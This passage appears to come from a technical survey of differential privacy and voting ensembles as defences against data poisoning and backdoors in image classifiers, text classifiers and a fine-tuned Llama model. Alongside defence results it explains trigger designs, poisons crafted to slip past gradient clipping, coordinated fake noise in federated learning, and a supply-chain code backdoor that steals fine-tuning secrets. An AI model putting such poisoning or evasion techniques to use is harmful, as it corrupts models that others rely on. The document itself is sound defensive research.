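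However, these runs had almost no privacy guarantee. With a noise multiplier of 0.1, a single step on a batch containing a given image has $\mu = 10$ in Gaussian differential privacy, and each image takes part in about 60 steps. Dong, Roth and Su see almost no protection once $\mu$ reaches 6. Clipping without noise worked just as well against the backdoor, so the defense did not depend on a strong privacy guarantee.

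The attack was also spread thinly, because each digit had its own wrong label and the network had to learn ten rules. Even at the highest poisoning rate, an average batch of 200 held ten poisoned images, about one for each digit, and 19 clean images of each digit. Once clipping limits the length of every gradient, a single poisoned image is unlikely to outweigh 19 clean ones. The thin spread may also be why ordinary training learned the backdoor only half the time from 300 poisoned images.

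### Half of one class in CIFAR-10

Other early results were less encouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), which introduced "gradient shaping", tested DP-SGD against several kinds of poisoning, and Razmi and colleagues considered its backdoor results unpromising.

 They suspected that differences in settings explained the disagreement, and varied the settings one at a time.

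Their attack on CIFAR-10 gave half the images of one class the same patch and the same wrong label. It was more concentrated than the attack on MNIST, and it almost always worked on the undefended model. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted or flipped copies of the images, because it weakens backdoors by itself and would have made the defence look more effective than it was.

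The MNIST model was a small convolutional network trained from scratch. For CIFAR-10, ResNet50, a large network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, turned each picture into a list of features. DP-SGD then trained two new layers on top, with roughly half a million weights. The poisoned data did not change the rest of the network, so these CIFAR-10 results describe private fine-tuning. A network trained privately from scratch on CIFAR-10 might behave differently.

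The sweeps below all use CIFAR-10. Razmi and colleagues report very similar results on MNIST. They plotted the sweeps as curves without listing the values, so the findings describe the direction of each effect more than its exact size.

### More noise lowers accuracy and ASR together

In the first sweep, they fixed the clipping norm at 1.2, a typical value for CIFAR-10, and raised the noise multiplier. Clean accuracy and ASR both fell. The accuracy lost for a given drop in ASR depended on the optimizer, the rule that uses gradients to update the weights. Plain SGD resisted the backdoor better than RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts its step size, but lost slightly more accuracy.

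The two numbers fall together because the noise is the same for every example. At the batch size of 512 given in the 2023 preprint by Razmi and colleagues, a batch contains on average about 26 poisoned images, 26 clean images of the base class and 51 images of each class that the attacker didn't alter. The gradients of the 26 poisoned images point in similar directions, since the images share a patch and a label. Noise strong enough to drown out these gradients comes close to drowning out the 51 gradients from an unaltered class, which are probably less alike.

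The noise is large in absolute terms too. With a clipping norm of 1.2, the 512 clipped gradients add up to a vector of length 614 at most. At a noise multiplier of 5.6, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 6.7, so the noise vector over half a million weights has a length of about 4,900. Any single step is therefore mostly noise. The model still learns because noise from different steps partly cancels, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction. Patterns that few examples share, or that examples push towards only weakly, take the longest to learn. These include small backdoors, but also unusual kinds of clean images.

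*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found the same trade-off when a server clips each user's update and adds noise to the average. Clipping bounds low enough and noise high enough to stop the backdoor also made the shared model much less accurate on its main task.

### The clipping norm can be too small or too large

In the second sweep, Razmi and colleagues held the noise multiplier at 5.6 and varied the clipping norm $C$. Neither accuracy nor ASR rose or fell steadily as $C$ increased. The two extremes of the DP-SGD formula help to explain this.

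Suppose first that $C$ is so small that every gradient is longer than $C$. Clipping then keeps only the direction $u_i$ of each gradient, and the update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta C}{L}\left(\sum_i u_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right).$$

Here $C$ only scales the whole step. Halving it has the same effect as halving the learning rate $\eta$ and doesn't change the balance between gradients and noise. If $C$ is very small, the weights hardly move and the model learns little.

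Now suppose that $C$ is so large that no gradient reaches it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_i g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

Once $C$ exceeds the norms of all the per-example gradients, raising it further only adds noise, so accuracy tends to be best at an intermediate value. Du and colleagues' results on MNIST follow this pattern, although the differences are small. With 1% of the training set poisoned and a noise multiplier of 0.5, clean accuracy was 96.47% at $C = 0.5$, 97.47% at $C = 1$ and 97.18% at $C = 3$.

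The backdoor's success depends on how far the poisoned examples move the weights relative to the clean ones. In the earlier example with two weights, the clean gradients had length 0.5 and the poisoned gradient had length 5. With $C = 5$, the poisoned example moves the weights ten times as far as a clean one. With $C = 1$ it moves them twice as far, and with $C = 0.5$ equally far. Reducing $C$ further to 0.1 shrinks both gradients by the same factor, which slows learning but doesn't weaken the poison any further relative to the clean data.

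A defender choosing $C$ can easily measure clean accuracy but can't measure the ASR without knowing the trigger, and the best value for one may not be the best for the other. Razmi and colleagues make this point, but when they later compared DP-SGD with other methods, they picked settings that gave high accuracy and a low ASR, with priority to accuracy. A real defender could not have used the ASR to choose settings, so those comparisons may be somewhat optimistic.

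### Optimizer and learning rate

Razmi and colleagues ran both sweeps with RMSProp, SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, and SGD at 0.01. With SGD, how the ASR changed with the clipping norm depended on the learning rate. They reported no such dependence for RMSProp.

The first formula above suggests why SGD is so sensitive. When most gradients are longer than $C$, only the product $\eta C$ matters, so lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 has much the same effect as dividing the clipping norm by ten. RMSProp, by contrast, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If every gradient shrinks by the same factor, that average shrinks too, and the step stays about the same, so a small clipping norm does not necessarily lead to small steps.

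The exception to the usual ASR pattern was SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 with heavy noise and a small clipping norm. Razmi and colleagues suspect that under these settings the model can hardly learn what normal images look like and instead retains the triggers, which are repetitive and striking. If they are right, a defender who chooses a cautious value for every setting could end up with a model that has learned little about normal images but still has the backdoor.

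Their training curves partly support this guess. With no noise, the model's error on poisoned images fell below its error on clean images within the first few epochs, so the trigger was easier to learn. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the order was reversed, and DP-SGD resisted the poisoned images in the early epochs, so they suggest stopping training early. The trigger is therefore not learned first under all private settings, and they did not run a separate experiment to find out why it might be learned first under some of them.

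Another possible explanation is that a barely trained model may put many images in the target class whether or not they carry a patch, and the ASR would count all of these as successes. Testing the same images without the patch would distinguish between the two explanations.

Their later results are also harder to interpret because it is unclear which optimizer produced them. The appendix of the published version lists RMSProp with a learning rate of 0.001 for DP-SGD, on the grounds that DP-SGD needed an adaptive optimizer. One table in the preprint lists the same configuration. But two other tables in the preprint, which give the best settings for the comparison of methods, list SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a clipping norm of 2 for both datasets. The comparison therefore probably used SGD, but the published version omits those tables, so its readers would naturally assume RMSProp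 throughout. Anyone who repeats the experiment should try both, because the sweeps found that the optimizer affects how much the protection reduces accuracy.

Razmi and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD mitigated the attack, and that how much it did so depends on the noise, the clipping norm and the training settings. They give exact figures for only one near-perfect defence with DP-SGD, which reached 88.67% clean accuracy with an ASR of at most 1% against a weaker attack that poisoned 10% of the base class.

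### Text classifiers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, took the idea outside images. Their trigger was the phrase "differential privacy", which they put at the start of texts from a base class before changing the label. They used three datasets of very different kinds:

- IMDb has 25,000 training reviews of films, labelled positive or negative, with an average length of 292 words. They poisoned 100.
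- DBPedia has 560,000 descriptions from Wikipedia in 14 topics, with an average length of 67 words. They poisoned 500.
- TREC has 5,452 questions in six types, with an average length of 11 words. They poisoned 25.

On each they trained a simple model that averages word representations, a convolutional network and BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million weights. To correct the ASR for the problem in Razmi and colleagues' odd case, they took the share of triggered texts that the model puts in the target class and subtracted the share for the same texts without the trigger. This cancels out ordinary errors, and the result can be slightly negative.

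The next table shows how BERT's results changed as the noise multiplier increased, apparently with the clipping norm left at 1. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then corrected ASR, in percent.

| Noise multiplier | IMDb | DBPedia | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 / 90.7 | 95.6 / 75.0 | 95.8 / 100.0 |
| 0.005 | 87.6 / 90.8 | 99.1 / 99.2 | 96.2 / 100.0 |
| 0.01 | 86.4 / 4.3 | 99.1 / 0.0 | 96.2 / 100.0 |
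| 0.1 | 84.1 / −1.6 | 98.9 / −0.2 | 87.2 / 80.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.0 / −3.1 | 96.8 / −0.2 | 81.2 / 72.8 |
| 1 | 72.8 / −1.0 | 84.1 / 0.1 | 40.4 / 0.0 |

On IMDb and DBPedia, a noise multiplier of 0.005 did little against the backdoor, but at 0.01 the backdoor collapsed, while accuracy hardly changed. Noise this weak gives no meaningful privacy, as in Du and colleagues' MNIST runs, and Xu and colleagues report no $\varepsilon$.

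They highlight that the defence raised BERT's accuracy on DBPedia from 95.6% to 99.2%, but this may be mostly because the baseline was low. Most other settings reached about 99%, including several that did nothing against the backdoor, so the 95.6% run looks unlucky.

DP-SGD failed as a defence on TREC, even though only 25 training questions were poisoned. The backdoor in BERT survived until the noise had reduced accuracy to 40.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happened because TREC's questions are short, so a two-word trigger makes up a larger part of the text. Another possible reason is that TREC is the smallest dataset, so its 25 poisoned questions are a larger share of the training set than the 500 poisoned texts in DBPedia.

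Combining a tighter clipping norm with noise lowered the ASR more than either did alone in all three cases. For BERT on TREC, the ASR was 95.1% with only a clipping norm of $10^{-6}$ and 80.2% with only a noise multiplier of 0.1. Using both lowered it to 30.8%, with an accuracy of 87.4%. On DBPedia, each setting alone left the ASR above 99%, but the combination lowered it to 44.5% with no loss of accuracy. On IMDb, the combination lowered the ASR to 33.9%, compared with 50.1% for clipping alone and 90.8% for noise alone.

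In six of the nine pairs of dataset and model, DP-SGD could bring the attack success rate below 5% while losing less than five points of accuracy. This is a good result for a defence that needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it assumes that someone has chosen the right settings.

### A language model with three billion parameters

Recent tests on large language models are scarce. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report one in *AMULET* and note that the earlier studies they discuss used convex models or small networks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews in SST-2, a dataset with 67,349 training records. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The trigger was the meaningless string "cf", inserted at a random place in the text.

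Unlike the early tests on MNIST and BERT, this one used real privacy budgets. With 67 poisoned records, or 0.1% of the training set, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.87% | 98.93% |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 94.22% | 3.60% |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 90.09% | 1.96% |

At $\varepsilon = 8$, the definition of differential privacy guarantees practically nothing against 67 poisoned records, yet DP-SGD removed nearly all of the backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Tightening the privacy budget to $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered accuracy by another four points and added little protection. With 3,367 poisoned records, however, the backdoor worked about as well as it did without a defence.

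The ASR at $\varepsilon = 1$ may make the defense look more effective than it is. The task has two classes of about equal size, and the model misclassifies about 10% of clean texts. If it assigns only 2% of the non-target texts to the target class, it must misclassify roughly 18% of the target-class texts, unless the trigger itself changes the predictions. A model that rarely predicts the target class will have a low ASR for that reason alone. Waheed and colleagues do not report the errors by class, which would show whether this happened.

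They also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model rates as unlikely in context. Against the same 67 records, ONION left an ASR of 8.04% with a clean accuracy of 94.22%, the same accuracy as DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$. DP-SGD was thus competitive with a defence designed for text backdoors, at least for an attack of this size.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) tests DP-SGD against a different threat, in which an attacker hides malicious code in the software a victim uses to fine-tune a language model and extracts secrets from the training data. DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 4$ cut the attack's success to 0% but also erased more than half of the model's gains from fine-tuning. Because the attacker controls the code, they could also make it switch DP-SGD off.

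Some research on images has moved towards proofs of robustness. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* is one example, and it still uses MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Simple triggers and attackers who do not adapt

All of these backdoor tests used a few standard datasets. In all but one set of experiments, the attacker chose a patch, a phrase or a nonsense word as the trigger without looking at the model. In the exception, a second set of experiments by Xu and colleagues, the attacker knew the model and searched for the three words that would most damage its predictions. For the simple model on IMDb, the search returned "unfunny" three times.

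A clipping norm that stops one trigger can fail against another on the same data and model. For the convolutional network on DBPedia, a clipping norm of $10^{-5}$ held the fixed phrase to an ASR of 0.2%, but the optimised trigger reached 98.6%. At $10^{-6}$, the ASRs were 0.1% and 76.8%. Both triggers failed only at $10^{-7}$, where accuracy was still near 97%. On IMDb, the same kind of network at $10^{-5}$ was instead more vulnerable to the fixed phrase (51.6%) than to the optimised trigger (17.5%).

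Even that attacker did not design the poison to get past DP-SGD. *HaS-Nets* (2020) tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, using labels that push the model less abruptly towards the target class. Against DP-SGD with a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01, ordinary backdoors reached an ASR of 10–20% and those with softened labels reached 63%, possibly because the softened labels produce smaller gradients that clipping leaves intact. In federated learning, *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that noise weakened the backdoor as long as the malicious users added it as instructed. When they instead coordinated false noise that cancelled out in the sum, the average ASR was 90.3%, even with dedicated backdoor defences.

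## Is it the privacy or the clipping that protects?

DP-SGD needs both clipping and noise for its privacy guarantee, but a defence against backdoors may not need both. In Du and colleagues' MNIST runs, clipping alone worked as well as clipping with noise.

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reasoned that poisoned examples can affect a model only through their gradients, so a defence that controls gradients should work without knowledge of the attack. They called this gradient shaping and used DP-SGD as a ready-made example, ignoring the privacy budget.

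### Poisoned gradients stand out, at least at first

They first compared the lengths of poisoned and clean gradients, and the angle between them, in ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST. They measured the angle with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Some poisoned examples contradict the clean data. In a test of this case, pictures of coats were overlaid on 100 pictures of dresses, which kept the label "dress" and were added to 10,800 clean pictures. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones. The cosine similarity between the two was negative, so they pushed the model's weights in conflicting directions. The length gap was even larger when a network that had already learned the clean data was retrained, because its clean gradients had shrunk.

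A patch backdoor behaved differently. Hong and colleagues put a white square in the corner of 1% of the training images, labelled those images "coat", and retrained the same network for 20 epochs. The poisoned gradients stood out in the early epochs, but the difference faded, and by the end the cosine was close to zero. They conclude that the network had learned the square as a new feature that hardly conflicts with what it had learned before.

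Clipping therefore has to act early against a backdoor, because the poisoned gradients leave little to clip once the network has learned the trigger. If clipping slows that learning from the start, though, the poisoned gradients may stay long and clipping may keep shortening them. Hong and colleagues did not measure this case or test whether DP-SGD lowers a trigger's success rate. Razmi and colleagues call the backdoor results in Hong's paper unpromising, but all the attack results in that paper concern other kinds of poisoning.

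### Clipping stops one poisoned example but not several

The main test used clean-label targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger. The attacker picks one test input as the target and takes an example from another class. They alter that example slightly until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target, and they keep its correct label. A model trained on the altered example tends to give the target that label.

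Hong and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knew the model's weights and added the poison when the defender retrained a finished model. For each target, the attacker could try up to 100 candidate examples, and the attack succeeded if any one of them worked after any epoch of retraining.

One model was a linear classifier that sorted 10,000 shopping records from the Purchase-100 dataset into 100 customer types. A single poisoned record succeeded against 46.58% of targets. A clipping norm of 0.1, with no noise, cut this to 9.33%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. For a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a clipping norm of 1 cut the success rate to 1.33%, and the network lost 4% of its accuracy.

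The backdoor was harder to defend against on CIFAR-10. Clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A run with a noise multiplier of 0.4 gave the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy. That run presumably used a looser clipping norm, since adding noise alone is unlikely to restore accuracy.

Clipping did much less against an attacker who could add several poisoned records. On the shopping data, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm from 8 down to 0.1, although the average number of poisoned records the attacker needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 at a clipping norm of 4 cut the success rate to 7.14% and raised the average number of records needed to 27.5. But the model lost 75% of its accuracy, which is too much for a useful defence.

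Hong and colleagues blame the constant size of the noise. Gradients shrink as a model learns, so the same noise does more damage late in training. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length of the previous epoch, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

Later papers disagree about what these results show. Waheed and colleagues cite them as evidence that clipping alone gives the benefit, while *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on a stronger poisoning attack, cites them as evidence that noise is the key factor. Clipping provided most of the protection against one poisoned example, but noise was necessary against several. The second result seems more relevant to backdoors, which normally use many poisoned examples.

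Hong and colleagues also asked whether private training helps if the defender can use it in only one of two stages. They trained the shopping model on clean data and then retrained it on poisoned data, using a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01 in the stages with DP-SGD's changes:

| First training, clean data | Retraining, poisoned data | Success with one poison | Success with several | Average number needed |
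|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.58% | 100% | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | Clipping and noise | 17.81% | 61.64% | 2.47 |
| Clipping and noise | Ordinary | 16.67% | 100% | 3.47 |

In the last row, the one-poison attack failed about as often as in the row above, even though neither clipping nor noise was applied to the poisoned gradients. Some of the protection must have come from the model that retraining started from. In a toy experiment with two-dimensional data, a model trained with DP-SGD was more confident near its decision boundary, and Hong and colleagues think an attacker has to change such a model more to flip a prediction. So DP-SGD may help in other ways besides limiting the influence of poisoned examples.

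They found one attack that clipping could not weaken. It was designed to lower overall accuracy, and 3,970 of its 4,320 poisoned examples were copies of the same picture of a coat. With a clipping norm of 2, the attack reduced a linear model's accuracy by 21.7%, compared with 17.8% without a defence. Clipping shortens each gradient, but thousands of identical gradients still add up. They call the attack unrealistic, but the images in a patch backdoor also share a pattern and a label, so their gradients may add up in a similar way.

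### A private method without clipping

Oprea and Jagielski argue that differential privacy itself does not defend against poisoning, and that DP-SGD resists attacks because clipping makes training robust. To separate the effects of privacy and clipping, they used objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the training objective and does no clipping. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the random term vanishes and the method becomes ordinary training, so any difference between its results and those of ordinary training comes from the privacy.

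They used their five mislabelled copies of one test input as the attack. They scored each defence on vulnerability (0 if the defence undoes the attack, 1 if it makes no difference) and on friendly fire, the chance that the defence raises the error on other inputs by more than a set tolerance. For both scores, they measured error by the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

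The experiments used logistic regression models trained on artificial points on a circle and on the threes and fives of MNIST. The table gives the median vulnerability over the attacked inputs, with the middle half of the results in brackets, and the median friendly fire at a tolerance of 0.1.

| Data | $\varepsilon$ | Private accuracy | Vulnerability | Friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.27) | 3% |
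| Artificial | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 (1.74 to 2.34) | 11% |
| Artificial | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 (3.81 to 5.30) | 31% |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 (7.07 to 41.87) | 19% |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 (9.14 to 57.76) | 28% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 (10.41 to 88.02) | 37% |

Both scores got worse as the privacy got stronger. Oprea and Jagielski also found that the inputs easiest to poison were the ones private models most often got wrong. The correlation between the damage from one poisoned example and the private models' accuracy on that input was −0.96 on the artificial data and −0.83 on MNIST.

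They then trained on the MNIST digits with clipping and no noise. Without clipping, this model was 95.7% accurate.

| Clipping norm | Accuracy | Vulnerability | Targets for which clipping helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 (−0.57 to 3.50) | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 (−0.50 to 2.08) | 60% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 (0.01 to 5.00) | 45% |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 (1.09 to 21.06) | 25% at most |

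A negative score means that the clipped model, trained on poisoned data, had a lower loss on the target than the ordinary model had before the attack. At nearly the same accuracy, median vulnerability was 0.24 with a clipping norm of 0.2 and 16.52 with objective perturbation at $\varepsilon = 1$. This comparison is the best evidence for their view that clipping is the useful part.

The evidence that clipping helps in absolute terms is weaker. The clipping experiment had only 20 targets, so the 45% to 60% in the table means 9 to 12 targets, about what a coin toss would give. It also did not combine clipping with noise, so it cannot show what noise adds to clipping in DP-SGD.

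### Loss ratios, linear models and copied images

A high vulnerability score does not always mean that the attack succeeded, because the score compares losses. Suppose an ordinary model gives the correct label a probability of 99% before the attack and 98% after it, and a private model gives it 85% after the same attack. All three predictions are correct, but the private model's vulnerability is about 15. Private training often makes a model less confident, and lower confidence raises the score sharply when the attack has done little damage to the ordinary model.

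The smallest clipping norm had the worst score, but that probably reflects a poorly trained model, with 88% accuracy, more than the attack. In logistic regression on inputs of length 1, which is how Oprea and Jagielski scaled their images, the length of an example's gradient is roughly the probability that the model gives to the label the example doesn't have. If the model is 97% sure that a mislabelled copy is mislabelled, the copy's gradient has length 0.97. A correctly labelled image with the same confidence has a gradient of length 0.03, so the copy has about 32 times as much influence on the model. Clipping at 0.2 reduces this to less than 7 times, and clipping at 0.05 to less than twice. The smallest norm therefore weakened the poison most.

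The correlation result is harder to dismiss because it used the private models' actual mistakes, but it may matter less for backdoors. It concerns hard inputs, such as a 3 that looks like a 5, which either noise or a little poison can cause a model to misclassify. A backdoor attacker wants to control how the model classifies every image of the base class, and most of those are easy to classify correctly when the model has not learned the trigger.

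Linear models also limit what clipping can do. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that clipping in a convex linear model amounts to training with a different loss. For linear regression, *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) gives the result explicitly. If $r$ is the gap between the prediction and the label, clipping at $C$ turns the squared loss $\tfrac12 r^2$ into the Huber loss:

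$$\ell_B(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le B,\\ B\left(|r| - \tfrac12 B\right) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad B = \frac{C}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

For large errors the loss now rises in a straight line, so a badly mislabelled example has the same influence, $C$, however implausible its label is. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) describes an earlier finding that, for this kind of reason, clipping the gradients of the weights does little to counter wrong labels. The equivalence does not hold for deep networks in general, where clipping might work better or worse.

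Oprea and Jagielski acknowledge that their results conflict with experiments by Du and colleagues, who found a benefit from private training with much larger models. Oprea and Jagielski suggest that privacy may affect neural networks and linear models differently.

Their claim that privacy itself is no defence also needs a qualification for very small attacks. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) states a known result about estimating statistics. If an $\varepsilon$-private method fails to reach a given accuracy with probability at most $\beta$, then after an attacker changes up to $\ln(1/\gamma)/\varepsilon$ records, it fails with probability at most $\beta/\gamma$. For example, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 1\%$, a method that fails 0.1% of the time on clean data fails at most 10% of the time after an attacker changes four records.

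This result measures accuracy against the true answer, while Ma and colleagues' theorem only compares one private model with another. But this result requires a private method that rarely fails on clean data, and private models often fail on the hard images in their experiment. The requirement becomes demanding for large attacks. The general theorem in *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) guarantees robustness to a fixed share of bad data only if the private method's chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows.

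### Noise against actual triggers

Xu and colleagues tested this most directly for backdoors by varying clipping and noise separately on nine pairs of text dataset and model. The table gives the highest clean accuracy, in percent, among the runs that brought the corrected attack success rate below 10%. The noise runs apparently kept a clipping norm of 1, which by itself did little against the backdoor.

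| Dataset | Model | Clipping only | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Word averaging | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| IMDb | Convolutional | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| IMDb | BERT | 84.8 | 86.4 |
| DBPedia | Word averaging | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| DBPedia | Convolutional | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| DBPedia | BERT | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| TREC | Word averaging | 43.9 | 69.6 |
| TREC | Convolutional | 32.4 | 42.0 |
| TREC | BERT | none | 40.4 |

On IMDb and DBPedia, noise and clipping each stopped the backdoor at almost the same accuracy. Noise did better on TREC, though both ruined the convolutional network. The gap for word averaging on TREC is partly due to the 10% cut-off, which one clipping run narrowly missed with an ASR of 12.3% and an accuracy of 68.0%. These results contradict a simple version of the clipping argument, in which noise contributes nothing.

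They also qualify the lesson from the multi-poison attack, because clipping alone stopped backdoors with 100 and 500 poisoned texts. However, this required clipping norms of $10^{-5}$ or less. Most gradients are probably longer than that, so part of clipping's apparent effect may have come from smaller training steps.

Experiments in federated learning also showed that noise can add to the protection from clipping. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reported that clipping alone and "weak" differential privacy, which adds a little noise to clipping, both reduced backdoors without hurting overall performance. Oprea and Jagielski concede that the noise seemed to help more than clipping alone, but caution that there were few runs.

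*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found the same pattern. In one setting, the backdoor succeeded 26% of the time with clipping alone and 14% with added noise. On Sentiment140, a dataset of tweets, the figures were about 43% and 35%. The noise was too weak to give users reasonable privacy. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, by contrast, clipping mattered more than noise, because the attacker's update was unusually large and clipping shrinks large updates.

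Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea provide evidence in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that the clipping protects. They used poisoning to measure how much a small group of examples changes a model, and reported the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with that change. With clipping and no noise, the formal $\varepsilon$ is infinite. Yet with an ordinary backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, they could demonstrate an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.11, so the backdoor changed the model very little. They got a higher figure only with a different attack designed to survive clipping.

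Privacy attacks show a similar gap between the guarantee and the protection in practice. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) tested an attack that infers whether a given example was in the training data. Clipping alone weakened the attack considerably. With larger clipping norms, adding very little noise made it no better than chance, although the provable $\varepsilon$ was still very large.

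At real privacy budgets, more noise seems to add little protection. When Waheed and colleagues put 673 poisoned records into Llama's training data, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 1 reduced the attack success rate from 54.67% to 50.19% and clean accuracy from 94.08% to 89.54%. They did not test clipping without noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the protection at $\varepsilon = 8$ came from clipping and how much from noise.

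Oprea and Jagielski showed that a private method can leave a linear model worse off than ordinary training does. The experiments with triggers show that noise can stop a backdoor too, often at levels far too low for meaningful privacy. A defender who doesn't need privacy therefore has little reason to aim for a small $\varepsilon$, and could start with clipping and add noise only while clean accuracy holds up.

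## Experiments with PATE and why voting teachers help

In PATE, unlike in DP-SGD, a poisoned example reaches only one of many teacher models. Razmi and colleagues were the first to test PATE against backdoors, and they got their best results with all of its noise turned off. Without noise, PATE is not differentially private, so something else must have stopped the backdoor, probably the teachers' vote.

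### One poisoned example, one vote

Suppose that 200 teachers vote on a picture: 150 for ship, 30 for plane and 20 for other classes. Ship leads plane by 120 votes. An attacker adds one poisoned example to one teacher's share of the training data, and at worst that teacher switches its vote from ship to plane. Ship loses a vote and plane gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After 59 such switches, ship is still ahead by 91 to 89. The 60th produces a tie, and the 61st makes plane the winner.

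At worst, $k$ poisoned examples reduce a lead of $L$ votes to $L - 2k$, so the label is safe as long as $L$ is greater than $2k$. This holds however the attacker designs the examples and whatever the teachers do with them, because the argument assumes that the attacker controls the vote of any teacher with even one poisoned example. Putting more poisoned examples into the same teacher's part of the data therefore gains the attacker nothing.

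A backdoor attacker wants one particular class, which may not be the runner-up. If the target class is frog and frog has only 5 votes, the attacker has to switch 73 teachers from ship to frog. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes how many training examples an attacker must change to get a specific output, rather than just a different one.

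The argument can fail in two ways. If the program assigns images to teachers by their position in a list, one inserted image shifts all the later ones and may change every teacher. Randomness in training can also change a teacher's vote even when its data stays the same.

### Deep Partition Aggregation and bagging

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the argument into a defence and dealt with both details. A fixed function of the image itself (the sum of its pixel values) decides which part it goes to, so no other image can affect its place. Within each part they sort the images and fix the random seed before training. There is no noise and no student. All the models vote on each test input, and ties go to the class with the lower number. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the prediction cannot change as long as the attacker adds or removes at most

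$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

training images. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is one extra vote for any rival that would win a tie. In the example above the formula gives 59 or 60, depending on whether plane or ship has the lower number. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the altered image may move to a different part and so affect two models.

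The table shows the results. Its last column gives the number of images that could be added or removed while half of the test images still had a correct, guaranteed label.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
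| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes, which helps because the guarantee can never exceed half the number of models. But each model then has less data, and weak models disagree more often, which shrinks the winning answer's lead. On MNIST, the extra votes matter more, since even models trained on only 20 digits each were 93.4% accurate when they voted together. On CIFAR-10, the smaller lead matters more. The definition of differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$ gave a useful limit for perhaps six to fifteen poisoned examples. Voting does far better than that on MNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10.

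Better models help a great deal. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can learn general features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels for the median test image. A patch backdoor changes the images too, so this guarantee does not cover it.

*Bagging* is an older way of building an ensemble, and Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a similar guarantee for it. Each model trains on $s$ examples drawn at random from all $n$, with replacement, so one poisoned example can end up in several models. What limits the attacker is that each sample is small. A sample misses all $k$ poisoned examples with probability $(1 - k/n)^s$. Suppose that the winning class gets a share $a$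 of the votes and the runner-up a share $b$. If the attacker alters $k$ existing examples, the label is safe when

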